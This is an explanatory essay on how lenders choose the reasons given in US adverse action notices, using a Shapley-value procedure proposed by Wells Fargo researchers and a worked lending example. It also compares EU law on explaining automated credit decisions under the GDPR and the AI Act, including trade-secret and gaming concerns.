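A CFPB final rule amending other parts of Regulation B also took effect on 21 July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use disparate impact, a statistical approach to finding lending practices that disadvantage a group, under the credit law. The rule kept the notices and the ban on treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues think notices mainly discourage this kind of discrimination.

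Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their record or correct a mistake in it. An accurate list of reasons does much to serve the first purpose but may not be enough for the second.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and for which the bank later sought a patent. It works as follows:

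1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the bank would approve.
3. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. List the *k* factors with the largest contributions.

(The bank's score is the log-odds of default, which rises as default becomes more likely.)

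For a fixed *k*, this picks the notice whose factors have the highest mean contribution. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it also ranks notices exactly as the following test of faithfulness does:

faithfulness of *N* = corr over *D* of ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* at the reference) , |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k* )

*N* is the set of factors in the notice and *D* is a random set of factors, drawn with weights that reproduce the Shapley values. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when *D* contains more of the notice's factors.

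We can apply this to the refused applicant, with a spotless reference and two reasons per notice:

| Notice | Mean contribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment, short history | 15 | 0.64 |
| high debt, short history | 15 | 0.64 |
| missed payment, high debt | 15 | 0.64 |
| low income with any other fact | 10 | 0.34 |

The procedure can't choose among the first three notices, although only the first two give sufficient reasons for the refusal.

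The first step can break this tie before the bank calculates any Shapley values. If the bank groups the missed payment and the debt into one repayment factor, the contributions become 30, 15 and 5, and the notice lists repayment and the short history. The bank can also avoid the tie by listing three reasons without grouping any factors.

### What the purpose of a notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues find good support for tying the reference to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. One of the two official methods compares the applicant with people who barely qualified, which also shows the applicant where they fell short. These points favour a reference close to the threshold over someone who qualified easily. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of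 every feature.

For the lending model, this advice narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't quite settle it. The earlier baseline was a narrowly approved applicant with a missed payment and a low income, and compared with that applicant, the refused applicant's short history gets all the points. Another approved applicant has a short history and a low income, and scores 30, the highest score at which the lender approves anyone with a short history. With this applicant as the baseline, the missed payment and the debt get 15 points each and the short history gets none.

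The first reference is closer to the threshold, so Shanklin and colleagues' argument supports using it. But a borrower who could repair their record sooner than build a longer history would learn more from the second.

How notices should treat joint effects remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on file. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving the short history and the credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant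 no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues reject a general rule of ranking factors by what happens when each one changes on its own, because a model may add a penalty when either of two factors is bad, as the lending model does with its 30 points. Under that rule, the refused applicant's notice would list the short history and the low income, even though low income never changes a decision.

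A fair division of credit is a reason to use Shapley values, but the official comments don't require the principal reasons to be the factors with the largest shares, and a notice doesn't show the shares. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who ranks factors by these shares still has to explain why dividing joint effects should determine which factors an applicant is told about. They leave the test's use of a correlation, and what it correlates, for later work.

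### Reasons for a refusal and changes that would reverse it

Suppose the lender's letter cites a missed payment and a short credit history. Both facts are true and together sufficient for a refusal, and their Shapley values are equal. An applicant might reasonably start with whichever is easier to fix, with these results:

| What changes | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment only | 60 | refuse |
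| high debt only | 60 | refuse |
| low income only | 55 | refuse |
| short history only | 45 | lend |
| missed payment and high debt | 30 | lend |

Clearing only the missed payment gains nothing, while waiting until the history is no longer short secures the loan.

The letter correctly lists facts that were enough for a refusal, but the applicant wants to know which changes would be enough for an approval. To reverse a refusal, a change has to remove at least one fact from every sufficient reason for it. A longer credit history would be enough for this applicant, because both sufficient reasons include the short history. Clearing the missed payment would leave the reason that includes high debt, so the applicant would also have to clear the debt.

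A more useful letter might read:

*We refused your application because of your short credit history, together with a missed payment and high debt. A longer history would have been enough for approval. Otherwise, you would have had to clear both the missed payment and the debt.*

This explanation gives three reasons, within the CFPB's suggested limit of four, and shows how they combine. Listing the contributions of 15, 15 and 15 in the letter would not have shown that.

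The letter would still need to specify how many months "short" means and explain that a missed payment may stay on file for years after the borrower has paid. The lender may also change its model before the applicant reapplies, so the letter can safely state only what would have changed this decision.

Applicants need a fuller list of reasons to correct errors than to find the easiest change. If the missed payment and the debt both belonged to someone else with the same name, correcting both entries would secure the loan. An applicant whose letter mentioned only the missed payment might correct that entry, receive a second refusal and conclude that the correction had made no difference. A letter that suggested only a longer credit history would help even less, because the applicant would wait instead of checking the file.

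### European law on automated credit decisions

European law is closer to requiring this kind of information. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, had failed to give the customer the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The remaining question was what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

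The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as requiring this description to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The customer has to be able to understand which personal data the company used and how.

*CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, from the technology law society SCL, reports that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, however complete it is. It also reports that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

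That second point describes what is missing from the lender's letter. The refused applicant would learn that a longer history would have led to approval and that clearing only the missed payment would not. But the Court presented this as one suitable way to explain a decision, not as a requirement in every case. The applicant also has to ask for the explanation, because it is part of the right of access to personal data, whereas an American lender has to send a notice without being asked.

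The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision.

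The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to apply from 2 August 2026, even though an amending law postponed the main obligations for such systems from that date to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law was in force by the end of July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

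On that reading, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. A borrower refused by a fully automated system before then probably has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Lenders have commercial reasons to keep explanations short. A scoring model is expensive to build, and a detailed letter might help a competitor copy it. In the Austrian case, national law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court did not accept this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. As the intellectual property firm Inventa notes,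 the judgment doesn't require companies to disclose source code or exact formulas.

The worry about copying has some basis. Suppose the refused applicant receives the full list of smallest changes that would secure the loan: a longer history, or clearing both the missed payment and the debt. Anyone who knows that the four marks can only count against people can work out all sixteen of the lender's decisions from this one letter, but not the points. A letter that mentioned only the longer history would reveal much less. If the model had hundreds of features, a single letter would reveal only a small part of it, but a competitor could collect many letters.

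Lenders also worry that applicants will game the model by changing the data it uses without becoming more likely to repay. For example, a borrower who knows that debt matters could move some of it into a relative's name for a month, whereas paying it off would leave the borrower with less to repay. A long credit history is harder to fake at short notice, so lenders can fairly safely advise applicants to build one.

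Under the American comments, a lender can't omit a principal reason just because applicants might exploit it. It can withhold the points and the threshold, and it doesn't have to say which combination of changes would have worked. This protects the model, but a refused applicant could receive a letter that meets the requirements, clear a missed payment because of it, and still be refused.
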